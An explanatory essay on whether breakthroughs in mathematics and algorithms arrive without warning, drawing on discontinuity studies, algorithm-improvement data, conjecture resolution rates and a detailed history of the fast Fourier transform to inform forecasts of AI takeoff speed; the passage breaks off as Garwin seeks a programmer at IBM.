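# Do breakthroughs in mathematics and algorithms arrive without warning? What the record implies for AI

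## What counts as a jump, and what counts as a warning

An algorithm is an exact list of steps that turns an input into an answer. Computing advances partly through faster machines and partly through better algorithms, which get more out of existing machines. One person working on paper can find a better algorithm, so researchers have asked whether a single new algorithm could abruptly raise the capability of artificial intelligence, and whether anyone would see it coming.

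The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the first possibility seriously. He argued that if one missing insight is all that holds back human-level AI, then once someone finds it "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes the passage and rejects it on the grounds that intelligence has too many parts for one insight to unlock and that AI research had advanced slowly and steadily for 60 years. But Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer co-invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would find it surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. It adds that how to look for one is less obvious. If so, outsiders will also find it hard to know where to look.

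The question is urgent because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and they disagree about which to expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the point when AI can replace an AI project's entire coding staff to the arrival of superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In December 2025, one of the project's forecasters gave 30% odds that AI would get from the first point to the second in under a year. In September 2026, a large group of researchers warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less.

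A government that misses the first signs of a takeoff lasting years can still catch later ones and correct its mistakes. If takeoff lasts months, the signs that come before it may be the only ones anyone can use, because there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error", as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts it.

### How the cost of an algorithm grows

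Suppose a clerk has a list of N names and wants to know whether any name appears twice. The obvious method is to compare every name with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. A cleverer method is to sort the list alphabetically, which takes roughly N log₂ N comparisons, and then read through it once, since any repeated names will be next to each other.

| Names on the list | Comparing every pair | Sorting, then reading down |
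|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 comparisons | about 42 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 21 million |

Computer scientists describe the difference by asymptotic complexity, meaning how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, N. The number of steps grows as N² for comparing every pair and as N log N for sorting. The measure ignores fixed multipliers, such as the half in N(N − 1)/2, because the rate of growth matters much more once the input is large enough.

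The table also shows that the size of an algorithmic breakthrough depends on the size of the problems people are solving. Sorting first saves almost no work on ten names, but it cuts the work by a factor of about 45 on a thousand names and about 24,000 on a million. Someone who discovers the idea while working on short lists may see no reason to tell anyone.

### Measuring a jump in years

"Breakthrough" is a word with no unit attached. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technology trends by a group that researches the future of AI, supplies one: years. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. In symbols,

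discontinuity = (new value − old value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years elapsed).

If a trend stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 a year, and a new development brings it to 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of growth at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything over 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks from the earlier trend, rather than missing the line because the line was a rough guess.

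AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that subtracting the elapsed years gives a discontinuity of zero when a field stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day. The method treats that progress as late rather than discontinuous, though contemporaries would no doubt have found the day astonishing.

The answer also depends on the curve used for the trend. If the same 600 units are treated as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year, which also starts at 2 units a year, the 95 years become about 81. The effect can be far larger with real data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, put it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But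 the sizes of Royal Navy warships, which she used as a proxy for ships in general, fit a hyperbola better. This curve steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date. Measured against it, the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

Some trends bend without jumping. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it did not see during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

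With those slopes, the formula gives 0.039 of improvement for a model that arrives three months after the last one at the new pace. The old pace would have needed almost 1.8 years for that, so the model is about a year and a half early, far short of the ten-year mark. Yet twenty months at the new pace would put the field ten years ahead of the old line without any single release counting as a jump, so anyone watching only for jumps may miss the change in pace. The French AI safety centre CeSIA treats speed and continuity as separate properties of takeoff in general, so a fast takeoff could still follow a smooth and predictable path.

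Much of mathematics has no trend. A conjecture is open until somebody proves it, and there is no agreed measure of partial progress. AI Impacts only scores a point if there are at least two earlier ones to compare it with, which rules out most famous theorems. For those, we should instead measure how much warning there was.

### Three surprises that people run together

When people say that nobody saw a breakthrough coming, they may mean any of three things, which often happen separately: the idea was new, a measured result jumped, or people suddenly recognized the value of an idea that had been around for years.

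In superconductors, materials that carry current with no resistance when cold enough, a new idea came before the largest jump in temperature. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), and they looked for it mostly in metals and alloys. In 1986 researchers found it at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic. Grace says this was mainly a shock to theory, because the temperature was not radically above the trend. AI Impacts measures the jump as 26 years of progress at the previous rate. The following year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years by the same measure.

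A jump can also happen with hardly any new ideas. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, while the previous record Grace knows of was around one mile. She suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels, but it could frighten Parisians. If she is right, someone trying to foresee the gun would have learned little from the science of artillery and more from what generals wanted.

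AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is closest to a case of sudden recognition. The type of network it used dated from the 1980s. AI Impacts found no jump in the contest's error rates equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but it had only two earlier years of results to compare against, so this finding is weak. Opinion did change abruptly. Within a few years, most of the field had moved to neural networks, which many researchers had dismissed.

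Someone who watches for breakthroughs by tracking benchmark scores would notice a jump in results but would miss a paper whose value nobody has yet recognized.

### When earlier work amounts to a warning

Almost every breakthrough has precursors, meaning earlier work that contains an idea, a tool or a partial result that the breakthrough used or repeated. Finding them afterwards is easy and proves little. A warning signal is something observable before the event that should have raised a careful watcher's estimate that it was near. A precursor earns that name only if it passes three tests:

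1. It existed before the breakthrough.
2. The watcher in question had access to it.
3. It was specific enough to raise the odds.

Under the second test, whether something counts as a warning depends on the person. OpenAI's loss curve bent in February 2026, and the public learned of it in November. In the meantime, the company's staff could see evidence that outsiders didn't have, although they needed several more models after the first good one to tell a new slope from noise. Similarly, an unpublished notebook can be a precursor for a historian even though it gave the author's contemporaries no warning.

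The third test is the demanding one, and probability theory makes it exact. A signal multiplies the odds of an approaching breakthrough by how often such signals appear when one is near, divided by how often they appear when none is. If an observer gives a result a 1% chance of arriving within five years, evidence four times as common before breakthroughs as at other times would raise that to about 4%. That is a reason to look harder, though far from a prediction. Evidence equally common either way, such as "clever people are working on it", leaves the estimate at 1%.

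Lead time runs from when a watcher could first have used a warning signal to the breakthrough. The precursor may have existed long before the signal became usable. For the 90-kelvin superconductor, lead time was about a year at most. The signal was the 1986 ceramic, which was public and showed that a family of materials nobody had properly searched could superconduct at temperatures theory seemed to forbid.

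The first intercontinental missile is a harder case. Before 1957 the quickest way to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York was by aircraft, in around 14 hours; the Soviet R-7 cut that to around 24 minutes. Grace thinks somebody watching the trends could have forecast the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so the distance it has to cover determines the speed it needs. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes roughly 7,000 knots, on a simplified calculation that ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. Rockets were improving faster than planes. Once they could cross an ocean, the speed record had to jump, and the distance set the minimum size of that jump, which makes this an unusually specific signal. But an American analyst may not have had the data to see it, because the Soviet Union did not publish its missile programme's progress. The analyst would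 have had to work from American rockets and intelligence reports.

### Hindsight, and the failures nobody writes up

Grace made that argument 63 years after the flight, knowing that rockets were the trend to watch. Once people know how something turned out, they overrate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It affects historians of science because the paper with the winning idea stands out today, even though dozens of others looked as good in the year it was published.

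The *Great Eastern* shows how far this can mislead. The hyperbola removes most of the surprise from the ship's size, but it also reaches infinity in the late 1860s. A Victorian forecaster who trusted it would have expected the *Great Eastern* and then, about a decade later, ships of unlimited size. In fact, on many measures, nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. The partial remedy is to pick a date before the event, use only what was on record by then, and judge the rival ideas of the time as generously as the one that succeeded.

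Selection bias starts earlier, when someone chooses which cases to study. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some by offering a bounty, and looked for trends likely to contain one. It says that its collection is skewed toward large discontinuities, and that the rates it found are at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A list of celebrated proofs and algorithms is even more biased, because every item on it succeeded.

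This bears directly on the third test. Suppose nine in ten great proofs followed a promising partial result. If nine in ten problems that went nowhere for fifty years also had one, a partial result would be worthless as a warning. Judging a signal therefore requires comparing how often it appeared before breakthroughs with how often it appeared when none came. The record of successes supplies only the first figure, and few people write the history of the false alarms needed for the second.

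Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Whether it is too early to act on a signal depends on how often similar signals have been false alarms.

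## How often progress has jumped

Predicting a rare event takes stronger evidence than predicting a common one, so a forecaster should start from how often jumps have happened. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology, choosing trends that seemed likely to contain one. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to a century or more.

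The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 jumps robust, meaning clear breaks from the earlier trend. Fourteen jumps were both robust and worth at least a century of progress. These came from just ten events, because one event can break several records. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was the fastest crossing yet for both passengers and military payloads.

The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun, the 1919 flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the R-7 missile and the 90-kelvin superconductor. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. None of the ten is an algorithm or a theorem.

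Four of these events set speed records for crossing the Atlantic. Planes, and later the R-7, produced a jump because the ocean is so wide. Planes got faster for years after 1903, but they couldn't affect this record until one could fly the whole distance, and then the record roughly quadrupled.

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured:

| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
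|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

One rich enthusiast can raise the record for ship size by a lot, because few people need the biggest possible ship. Large jumps are less likely in the speed of cleaning cotton, which many people are competing to improve. AI developers compete mainly on how well their systems do a job, so the third row is the closest comparison, though it includes only six trends.

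Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect AI as a whole to progress smoothly, even if parts of it jump. If progress requires solving several problems together, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, and that sum varies less than the individual gains do. I find the bottleneck argument weaker than it looks, because it assumes that other bottlenecks remain, and planes in 1919 had only one left.

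### How far the rates can be trusted

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one robust jump of a century or more. Because of how AI Impacts chose its trends, that is only a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It is loose partly because the researchers covered some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample of 50 technologies, which he considered roughly random, and found big jumps in 4 to 12 of them (8% to 24%).

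Yearly rates are even less reliable. AI Impacts' average across its trends is one robust, century-sized jump per thousand years, but some of the records go back millennia and have hardly any data for most of that time.

A jump often came with a lasting change of pace. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 90-kelvin material. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. So a jump is some warning of fast progress to come, although six of the 20 trends that jumped had no such change.

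### Image recognition and chess

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. In the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three figures are rough because they are based on only two earlier contests.

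Specialists were still amazed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the kind of network AlexNet used, wrote that the whole computer-vision community was "stunned". Yet he described the method as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, a very efficient implementation on graphics chips and eight months of tuning. AlexNet stunned the field with a jump of three to six years of progress. A ten-year threshold would miss such a jump, so it is too coarse for anyone worried about AI.

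AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for one visible jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. That year the association introduced both faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3. Other rating lists also jumped without changing their hardware, so the program accounts for part of the jump.

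IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in the middle of this steady climb. Newspapers treated the match as a turning point, but steady progress can still reach a milestone on a particular day.

### Algorithms on paper

Evidence from ships and guns may not apply well to algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to sort algorithms into 113 families, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted an improvement whenever a new method lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity, meaning its complexity on the least favourable input.

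The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and about half the families improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These were mostly problems whose first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplies the work. Someone later found a method whose steps grow only as a fixed power of the number of items, N. For 100 items, 2^N is about 10^30 steps, too many to run in practice, while N³ is a million.

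One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, a problem that comes up in genetics. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a method that took on the order of N³ steps. Within two years he had reduced this to N² and Michael Shamos to N log N, and by 1982 Jay Kadane had reached N. For a list of a million numbers, Kadane's method takes a trillion times fewer steps than the one from about five years earlier. Progress stopped there because any method has to read all N numbers.

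Sherry and Thompson contrast hardware, which improved smoothly, with algorithms, which made large but infrequent gains. Yearly averages hide this difference. An algorithm family that improves a millionfold all at once and doesn't improve again in 80 years still averages a 19% improvement per year.

How algorithms compare with hardware also depends on the size of the problem:

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
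|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

But the measure makes progress appear to come in jumps almost by definition. Worst-case complexity changes only when someone finds a method with a better growth rate, so it doesn't reflect years of tuning that make a program ten times faster.

It can also credit methods that nobody would use. An algorithm that takes 1,000N steps is faster than one that takes N² steps only when the problem has more than 1,000 items, and the multiplier can be far larger than 1,000. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990, which multiplies tables of numbers in fewer steps than its predecessors if the tables are big enough. To check whether such large multipliers are typical, they reconstructed the step counts, including multipliers, for the first and last algorithms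 in 65% of the families. The gains were nearly the same with multipliers included, which is good evidence that multipliers do not usually grow much between the first algorithm and the last. They acknowledge that the remaining 35% may include more cases where multipliers do grow.

Their check of the multipliers doesn't cover the other weakness, which is relying on the worst case. Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 method for linear programming had a much better worst-case guarantee than the older simplex method but was slower on the problems people actually had, because the inputs that make the simplex method very slow hardly ever turn up.

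### Algorithms in use

In a 2013 study, Grace measured running times, ratings and scores in six areas: logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and that improvements tended to be incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

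The logic problems show how this fits with the uneven progress Sherry and Thompson found. A program called a SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a long formula that make the whole formula true. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson don't count replacing one exponential method with another as an improvement. Yet Grace found that on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, two years apart, the best solving time fell by 35% on average. Some problems took as long as before, and others took almost no time at all. One problem that solvers had failed to solve in 3,000 seconds in 1994 took a hundredth of a second in 1996, though the researcher who published that example had picked his problems to illustrate fast progress.

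A broad average can rise smoothly while individual tasks suddenly go from infeasible to easy. A company that needs one problem solved may see a breakthrough in a year when the average rises by a few percent. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) makes the related point that one has to specify the attribute, the benchmark and the time resolution before calling an advance abrupt.

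Grace's data end in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning sped up afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This cannot settle whether the gains came in jumps, because their model assumes a constant yearly rate and fits it to the data. (Language models are harder again, because the size of the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses.)

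### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture's record consists of the date somebody proposed it and, if it has been settled, the date somebody settled it, with no score to track in between. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports what AI Impacts learned from those dates. The group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and estimated the share still open after any given number of years. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that includes unsolved conjectures by counting the years they have been open so far.

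The result fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. Half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

chance of resolution in any one year = 1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.6%

The second line doesn't depend on t, so a conjecture ten years old and one 300 years old each have about a 0.6% chance of being settled next year and about a 6% chance over the next decade. A problem's age is no reason to think that it is due to be settled or that it never will be. Among 100 such conjectures, though, one should be settled about every 20 months.

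It would be a mistake to conclude that proofs come without warning. The curve uses a single fact about each conjecture, its age, so all it can establish is that age is no help. Suppose that at every age 5% of open conjectures have a crucial partial result behind them, and that mathematicians settle 10% of these each year but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

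and the curve looks exactly the same. But someone who knew which conjectures had the partial result would know that they were 100 times as likely to fall.

The 117-year half-life is a rough estimate. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make it too short, and they may remember the hardest ones best, which would make it too long. The list also predates the AI-made proofs of 2025 and 2026, which may have raised the yearly rate.

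### Records come in bursts

Where people make repeated attempts at the same task, the time since the last success does carry information. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (May 2026), Yin and Wang analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets include superconductors, protein structures, 385 AI benchmarks, programming contests, Formula 1 lap speeds and a laboratory experiment in which volunteers improved a wheel. In each dataset, they looked for records, meaning attempts that beat all earlier ones.

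Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than they would if each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution. In that case, the nth attempt would be the best so far with probability 1/n, and 1,000 attempts would produce only seven or eight records on average. If every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. All nine datasets fell between these two patterns. Records also clustered, so a new one was more likely soon after the last record than after a long gap.

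To explain this, Yin and Wang treat a solution as a bundle of many components, each with its own score. With some fixed probability, an innovator throws the whole bundle away and draws every component afresh. Otherwise the innovator keeps the best known bundle and redraws one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. Each improvement therefore opens a new component that nobody has yet polished, and that produces the bursts. If n attempts have taken place and the last Q of them set no record, the model gives

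chance of waiting at least w more attempts ≈ 1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

When Q is small compared with n, the first factor is close to 1 for short waits. A drought then has about even odds of doubling in length, whether it has lasted 100 attempts or 1,000.

The model also predicts that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution and refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on a series of 19 programming contests. The early ones published every entry immediately, and later ones hid the entries for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval when entries were visible. This wasn't a randomized experiment, but the pace also picked up within the later contests once the entries became visible.

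A further prediction is that where solutions stay hidden, whoever holds the record should keep breaking it while everyone else falls behind. In data-science competitions, record holders' success rate did stay nearly constant, while the rate for other entrants fell roughly as 1/n. I would put less weight on this result because record holders may just be better at the task. Yin and Wang suggest that the same gap should open between AI companies that keep their best systems private and their rivals, but they have not tested this.

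Forecasters can treat one record as a reasonable sign that another will follow, but long-run totals are very hard to predict because early luck compounds. The study is less informative about jumps because it counts each improvement as one record, however small or large. Its main predictions are also the same for almost any mixture of fresh starts and small refinements, so a good fit doesn't show how much progress depends on rare leaps.

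### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that many discoveries credited to one person were also being pursued by others, who dropped their work when they saw the result in print.

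If different people often reach the same idea independently within a few years, breakthroughs may come with some warning. Those people were probably working from the same published results and tools, which an observer could also have studied. A group with a secret breakthrough also may not keep its lead for long.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the lists put quite different inventions under one name, so two people who each built "a telephone" count as having made the same discovery. A separate problem is that Merton's argument about abandoned work is hard to refute, because even a discovery with one discoverer counts as further evidence for his view.

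In 1979 the psychologist Dean Simonton showed that chance alone could produce much of the pattern, which I think is the most serious difficulty. Merton's collection of 264 cases includes 179 discoveries made twice, 51 made three times and 17 four times. Suppose that many people try independently and that each available discovery is made once on average. We would then expect about 60 triples and 15 quadruples for 179 doubles, which is close to the real figures. But under the same assumption, nobody makes 37% of the available discoveries. Duplicates are therefore compatible with many good ideas being within reach but unfound.

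It is also hard to tell from the lists when an idea became reachable, because they mix discoveries made weeks apart with others made decades apart. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and his central idea had been in print for more than thirty years when three botanists reported similar results in 1900.

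## The fast Fourier transform, found many times before 1965

The idea behind the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, went unnoticed for far longer than Mendel's. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote it down in about 1805. Several other people rediscovered it over the next century and a half, with little effect. In 1965 James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, and John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton and Bell Labs, published a version that researchers soon adopted in fields from seismology to sound recording.

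A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is in a signal, such as a recording of speech. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

### What the transform computes

Suppose a weather station records average monthly temperatures of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 22, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 degrees from January to December. A discrete Fourier transform (discrete because it works on separate readings) expresses them as a sum of waves, each with a whole number of cycles a year.

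To measure the wave with k cycles, picture each reading as an arrow whose length is the temperature. January's arrow stays put, February's turns by k twelfths of a circle, March's by 2k twelfths, and so on. Then add the arrows end to end. If temperatures really do rise and fall k times a year, the long arrows point in roughly the same direction and the total is long. Otherwise the arrows nearly cancel. In symbols, for N readings x(0) to x(N − 1),

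X(k) = x(0) + x(1)·w^k + x(2)·w^(2k) + … + x(N − 1)·w^((N − 1)k)

where w is the complex number e^(2πi/N). Multiplying by w turns an arrow by one Nth of a circle.

If a step is one multiplication and one addition, each total takes N steps. There are N totals, one for each k from 0 to N − 1, so the direct method takes N² steps, or 144 for twelve months.

### The shortcut

The direct method repeats the same calculations. From January to April, April to July, and July to October, a wave with one cycle a year advances by a quarter turn each time, a wave with five cycles by one and a quarter turns, and a wave with nine by two and a quarter. Whole turns make no difference, so the three waves look identical in those four months, and one sum over those months can be used for all three.

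The same is true of the four months that start with February and the four that start with March. Multiplying by i makes a quarter turn, so the sums for these frequencies are:

- January group: 2 + 12i − 22 − 12i = −20
- February group: 4 + 16i − 20 − 8i = −16 + 8i
- March group: 8 + 20i − 16 − 4i = −8 + 16i

Each is one output of a short Fourier transform on four readings. The February group starts a month late and the March group two months late, so both need a further turn before they join the January group. These turns are called phase factors, and they differ between the three frequencies:

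| Cycles a year | Turn for February group | Turn for March group | Total of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 60° | −55.7 |
| 5 | 150° | 300° | −0.3 |
| 9 | 270° | 540°, the same as 180° | −4.0 |

Dividing a total by 6, half the number of readings, converts it to degrees of temperature. The yearly wave therefore swings 9.3 degrees either side of the average, and the minus sign means that it is coldest in January. The five-cycle wave is almost absent. (On twelve readings, nine cycles a year look the same as three, so the −4.0 belongs to a small three-cycle wave.)

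The whole transform needs twelve group sums of four steps each, which is 48 steps, and then twelve totals of three steps each, which is 36. That makes 84 steps instead of 144.

The same thing works for any N that is a product, N = ab. Put the readings into a groups of b, so that reading number am + r is the mth member of group r. Then

X(k) = sum over r of w^(rk) × [sum over m of x(am + r)·w^(amk)]

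The bracket is the short transform of group r. It has the same value for k and k + b because w^(ab) = 1, so it needs calculating for only b values of k. The brackets take N × b steps and the outer sums take N × a, for a total of N(a + b).

Cooley and Tukey point out in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series* that the short transforms can use the same trick. The number of steps is then N times the sum of all the factors. For N = 1,024, the product of ten twos, the direct method takes 1,048,576 steps. A single split into 2 and 512 roughly halves that. Splitting all the way down takes 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 steps, but half of these multiply by 1. Skipping them leaves 10,240 steps, which is N log₂ N and about a hundredth of the direct method's total.

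*The Fast Fourier Transform and Its Applications* (Cooley, Lewis and Welch, 1969) describes a trial on 2,048 readings from an Alaskan earthquake. A conventional program took 1,567.8 seconds and the FFT took 2.4 seconds, making it about 650 times faster. Based on step counts alone, the FFT should have been about 186 times faster, so the conventional program was probably inefficient in other ways too. If computer speed was doubling every two years, the same gain from hardware would have taken almost 19 years. That is a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale.

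### Who found it, and what each version lacked

| Who | What they had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss, about 1805 | The essentials of the method | Readers: it appeared in 1866, after his death, in Latin |
| Carl Runge, 1903 and 1905 | Shortcuts based on the symmetry of waves | A better growth rate: the work still rose as N² |
| Runge and König, 1924 | A way to build a transform of 2N readings from two transforms of N | Prominence: it was a short passage among the other shortcuts |
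| G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos, 1942 | The same doubling step, with timings for hand calculation | Large problems, and a computer to run them on |
| I. J. Good, 1958 | A full method of splitting N into factors | Flexibility: no two factors could share a divisor |
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | A method for any factors, and a program | Novelty, as it turned out |

Good's restriction means that his version can split 12 into 3 and 4 but can't split 1,024 at all, because any two factors of 1,024 are both even. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2019) credits Cooley with being the first to work out the intricate indexing and storage that a widely usable program needed. His program wrote each new result over the old data, so it needed no extra memory.

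Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, traces who learned from whom and corrects a history he helped write in 1967. He had believed that Lanczos took the doubling step from Runge. When he reread the 1942 paper, he saw that Lanczos credited Runge only with the symmetries and had apparently found the doubling himself. One line of later work did draw on Runge and König, through a 1930s German handbook by Karl Stumpff that cited them.

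Gauss influenced none of the later inventors. Cooley heard about Gauss's work some years after 1965 from Herman Goldstine, who was writing a history of numerical analysis. Cooley obtained a copy, found he couldn't read the Latin, and put it aside for his retirement. Three researchers at Rice University had it translated before he got to it.

### Why small problems hid the gain

Danielson and Lanczos's own timings suggested that the work grew roughly as N log N. They reported that their method took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. Growth as N² would have made the last figure 640 minutes, and growth as N log N would have made it 160. Yet Lanczos wrote only that "if desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times", and he valued it as much for catching arithmetical mistakes as for saving labour. On the same pattern, 1,024 coefficients would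 have taken about 60 hours by hand, and few people had a reason to do such a long calculation.

Runge's symmetries were also the better choice for most hand calculations. They could cut the work for N readings by a factor of eight, to N²/8 steps, which is fewer than the doubling method's N log₂ N until N reaches about 44. At 1,024 readings, the doubling method needs about a thirteenth as many steps.

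When electronic computers arrived, programmers had them use the familiar hand methods. Cooley and colleagues report that programs were using hundreds of hours of computer time on N² procedures when the faster method was already in books that specialists used. Even Lanczos didn't promote it. He gave the 1942 paper a few words and a footnote in his 1956 textbook, and Cooley found no reference to it in Lanczos's 1966 book on Fourier series.

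Computers made better algorithms matter by letting people attempt much bigger problems. Yet some specialists doubted that faster algorithms were worth looking for. In 1952 someone asked a professor of numerical analysis why anyone should work on them, now that large, fast computers could run the known ones.

### Overloaded computers and a flood of data

According to a well-known remark from the early 1950s, the few computers then running could meet the whole world's needs. Cooley recalls that by 1965 the existing machines were at capacity and customers put new ones into use as fast as manufacturers could build them.

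Meanwhile, engineers had developed analog-to-digital converters, which record a changing voltage as numbers. These could take several hundred thousand readings a second. At 200,000 readings a second, transforming one second of signal takes 40 billion steps by the direct method and about 3.5 million by the FFT.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already worked out digital methods for processing speech, music and images, but the methods required too much computing to be practical. Cooley says their excitement about the algorithm was the first really impressive evidence he saw of its importance. One of them, Tom Stockham, used the algorithm to restore old recordings of the tenor Enrico Caruso.

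Another early user, Janine Connes, had infrared measurements with about 512,000 readings in a single record. Cooley puts the FFT's advantage for a record of that size at a factor of about 12,800. But her data did not fit in the fast memory of any existing machine, so she could not compute the spectra of the planets without further programming.

### How Garwin got it noticed

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, served with Tukey on President Kennedy's science advisory committee. At a meeting in 1963, Garwin took notes as Tukey showed him that factoring N into a × b reduces the work to N(a + b) steps, and that factoring repeatedly reduces it to N log N.

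Garwin had an urgent use for this. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, which held up a treaty banning nuclear tests, so he wanted to detect explosions from far away by their seismic waves. He also hoped to locate submarines by sound. Garwin took his notes to IBM's research centre and asked for someone to write a program.

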